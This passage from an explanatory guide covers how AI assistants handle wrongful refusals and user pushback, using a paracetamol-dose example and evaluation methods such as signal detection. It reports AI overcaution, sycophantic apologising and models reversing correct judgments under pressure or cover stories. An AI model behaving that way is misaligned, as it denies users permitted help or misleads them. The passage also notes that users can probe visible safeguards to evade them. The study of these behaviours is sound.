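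| Show the check | "If each sachet contains 1,000 mg, you've had 2,000 mg. That leaves 2,000 mg, or four tablets. The sachet will give the exact amount." |
| Say what remains uncertain | "Your limit may be lower if you weigh under 50 kg, drink heavily, or have liver or kidney problems. A pharmacist can tell you." |

The reply explains why the refusal was wrong but not what caused it. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, so "I misread your question as a request for a diagnosis" might be made up, and the man would have no way to check it. He can check that the limit is on the packet. The reply also avoids "Now that I know your intentions are good", which would imply that he had been under suspicion.

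The assistant could give the limit without asking anything first, because the limit was the same whatever the user answered. It would have been useful to ask straight afterwards, "Have you taken anything else today with paracetamol in it?", because his answer changes how many tablets he can take.

### When the assistant should not give way

Suppose the man then writes that eight tablets is a ridiculous limit. He says that he is a big man, that he has taken twelve before without trouble, and that since the assistant was wrong to refuse him, it is probably wrong about this too.

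This time, nothing he has said affects the limit. It isn't higher for large adults, and taking twelve tablets once without noticing any harm doesn't make that dose safe. The earlier mistake was about whether to answer, so it isn't evidence about the dose. The assistant might write: "The limit is still 4,000 mg in 24 hours, including the sachets, and it isn't higher for bigger people. Too much paracetamol can damage your liver before you feel ill. If you've already gone over the limit, you need medical help now, even if you feel fine. If the pain isn't under control, a pharmacist can suggest something else."

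The reply contains no apology because nothing has changed. Models often apologise even when they keep their answer. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models' answers with 2,310 scripted objections, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to accusations that the advice could cause harm. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, but 85% of replies apologised, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those (about a fifth of all replies) kept the claim, so an apology was a poor guide to whether the answer had changed.

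These figures combine right and wrong first answers, and a model should keep its claim only if the claim is right. How often models dropped their claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

When the challenge concerned health advice, the models referred the user to an outside authority, often a doctor, in 57% of replies. A referral makes sense for the man's pain, but it would be a poor substitute for repeating the limit. If the assistant wrote only "You should ask a pharmacist about that", he could think that twelve might be all right.

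### Evasion, fatigue and pressure

Giving reasons for a refusal can help people get round the rule behind it. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with some safeguards that users couldn't see. After complaints, it promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request on national security grounds (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In a statement reprinted by Willison (2026), the company explained that making visible safeguards robust takes time because people can probe them. Hidden ones could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests, but it still called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, and developers using Anthropic's programming interface would get a reason for each refusal.

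The best way to address the worry about evasion is for the assistant to disclose the refusal and the general reason but keep the trigger private. It can say "I don't give instructions for making this compound" without revealing much that the user didn't know. If it said "I refused because you named these two ingredients together", a determined user would learn what to reword. The drawback is that an honest user would also find the trigger useful. Anthropic's explanation also suggests that a visible safeguard may have to block more harmless requests, at least at first.

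Long explanations can tire people. In *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), one of 12 people who used chatbots almost daily complained of "rereading to find the one line that actually mattered". In *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024), people who had worked with a robot wellbeing coach chose how it should respond to 12 kinds of mistake. They could pick several responses for each, and picked a brief apology 48 times, no response 32 times and a technical explanation only 6 times. These mistakes, such as misunderstanding the user or asking a generic question, differ from a wrong fact, which the user may need to check. In a 2025 study by Ashktorab and colleagues, people who compared chatbot apologies liked explanations better, but they also complained about unnecessary information.

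An assistant can give its reason in one sentence and save the rest for users who ask, but anything essential should be in the reply itself. In *Is That Clear?*, people could click to see the sources for each part of a plan, but they did so for fewer than half of the plans. The warning about the cold remedy should therefore be in the reply, but the history of the dosing rule can go behind a button.

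Inviting users to challenge an assistant's decisions also invites pressure to change them. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested models that judge which of two responses is better. When a follow-up message argued for the response they had rejected, the models reversed 49% of their decisions, and 74% when the message appealed to authority. Their agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%. In a further test, the arguments didn't steer models towards a chosen response any more than a neutral request to reconsider did, so the decisions were unstable once someone reopened them.

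A user's benign explanation can also lead an assistant to produce harmful material. In *Useless but Safe?*, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 8% at the first reply to 12% with explanations for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4% to 22% for GPT-5.4, and from 9% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Longer conversations give a model more chances to produce a harmful reply, so the explanations don't account for all of the rise. The simulated users were all innocent, but someone with a harmful purpose could have typed the same words as a cover story.

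These results are a good reason not to reconsider merely because a user insists, but they don't justify ignoring objections. When a user supplies something new, an assistant can reconsider its decision by asking what would happen if the new claim were false. By that test, it can give anyone the paracetamol limit, but it should refuse a request for a dangerous synthesis even if the user claims to be a chemist, because it can't check the claim and the harm could be severe. Developers who can verify people's credentials should do so outside the conversation. This rule is based on argument rather than direct evidence, though the large differences between models suggest that better training could make it less risky to listen to objections.

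### How to evaluate the conversation

Evaluators first need to know whether the assistant made the right decisions. Counting refusals isn't enough, because an assistant can refuse more dangerous requests simply by refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with a method from psychology called signal detection. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests the assistant refuses and *F* the share of safe ones, then

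*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher *d′* means the assistant is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. Two invented assistants show the difference.

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
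|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Second assistant | 97% | 25% | 2.6 | −0.6 |

The second assistant looks safer if the evaluators test only unsafe requests, but it is no better at telling the two kinds apart.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models different standing instructions and found that these mostly changed how ready the models were to refuse. Instructions to ask a question when the user's intent was unclear gave a slightly lower *d′* (2.28) than instructions to answer directly where possible (2.46). This is weak evidence against clarifying questions, because the analysis counted every response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse. A model that answered a dangerous request with "What do you need this for?" was therefore marked wrong, even though it had provided no dangerous information. Other evaluations make the opposite mistake and count such questions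 as refusals. With either scoring method, a test that stops after one reply can't show whether the question led to a better decision.

Evaluators should therefore score the assistant's decision at the end of the conversation, and test conversations in which users challenge justified refusals as well as mistaken ones. An assistant that gives way to every objection would correct all its mistaken refusals, but it would also abandon all the justified ones.

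Work by Mayne and colleagues suggests that evaluators can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If the assistant says it won't give a dose because the patient is a dog, it should respond differently when the patient is an adult human and everything else stays the same. Developers can also compare the stated reason with their records of which rule or filter blocked the request.

Evaluators need separate questions to test what users understood, because people can feel well informed and be wrong. After the refusal, they could ask the dog owner what the assistant held back, why, who decided to hold it back and what to do next. After the correction, they could ask the student whether 2100 will be a leap year. *Features as Rewards* (2026) includes a guide for scoring the wording of corrections, in which identifying the error and supplying a specific right answer scores high and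 a vague retraction scores low.

Evaluators can measure reliance by having the assistant give further advice, some of it wrong, and recording which advice people follow and which they check. They should also find out why people changed something. In *Is That Clear?*, two researchers read all 254 requests for changes to separate those from people who had noticed the planted mistake from those that only expressed a different taste.

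Finally, evaluators should ask people to rate both the reply and the assistant as a whole. Nahar and colleagues found that explaining occasional refusals made them more satisfying but didn't reliably change ratings of the system, so a study that used only one of these ratings could have reported a benefit or no effect, depending on which it used. Evaluators should also repeat the overall rating later in the session, because players' trust in the firefighting robot recovered only after they had kept working with it.
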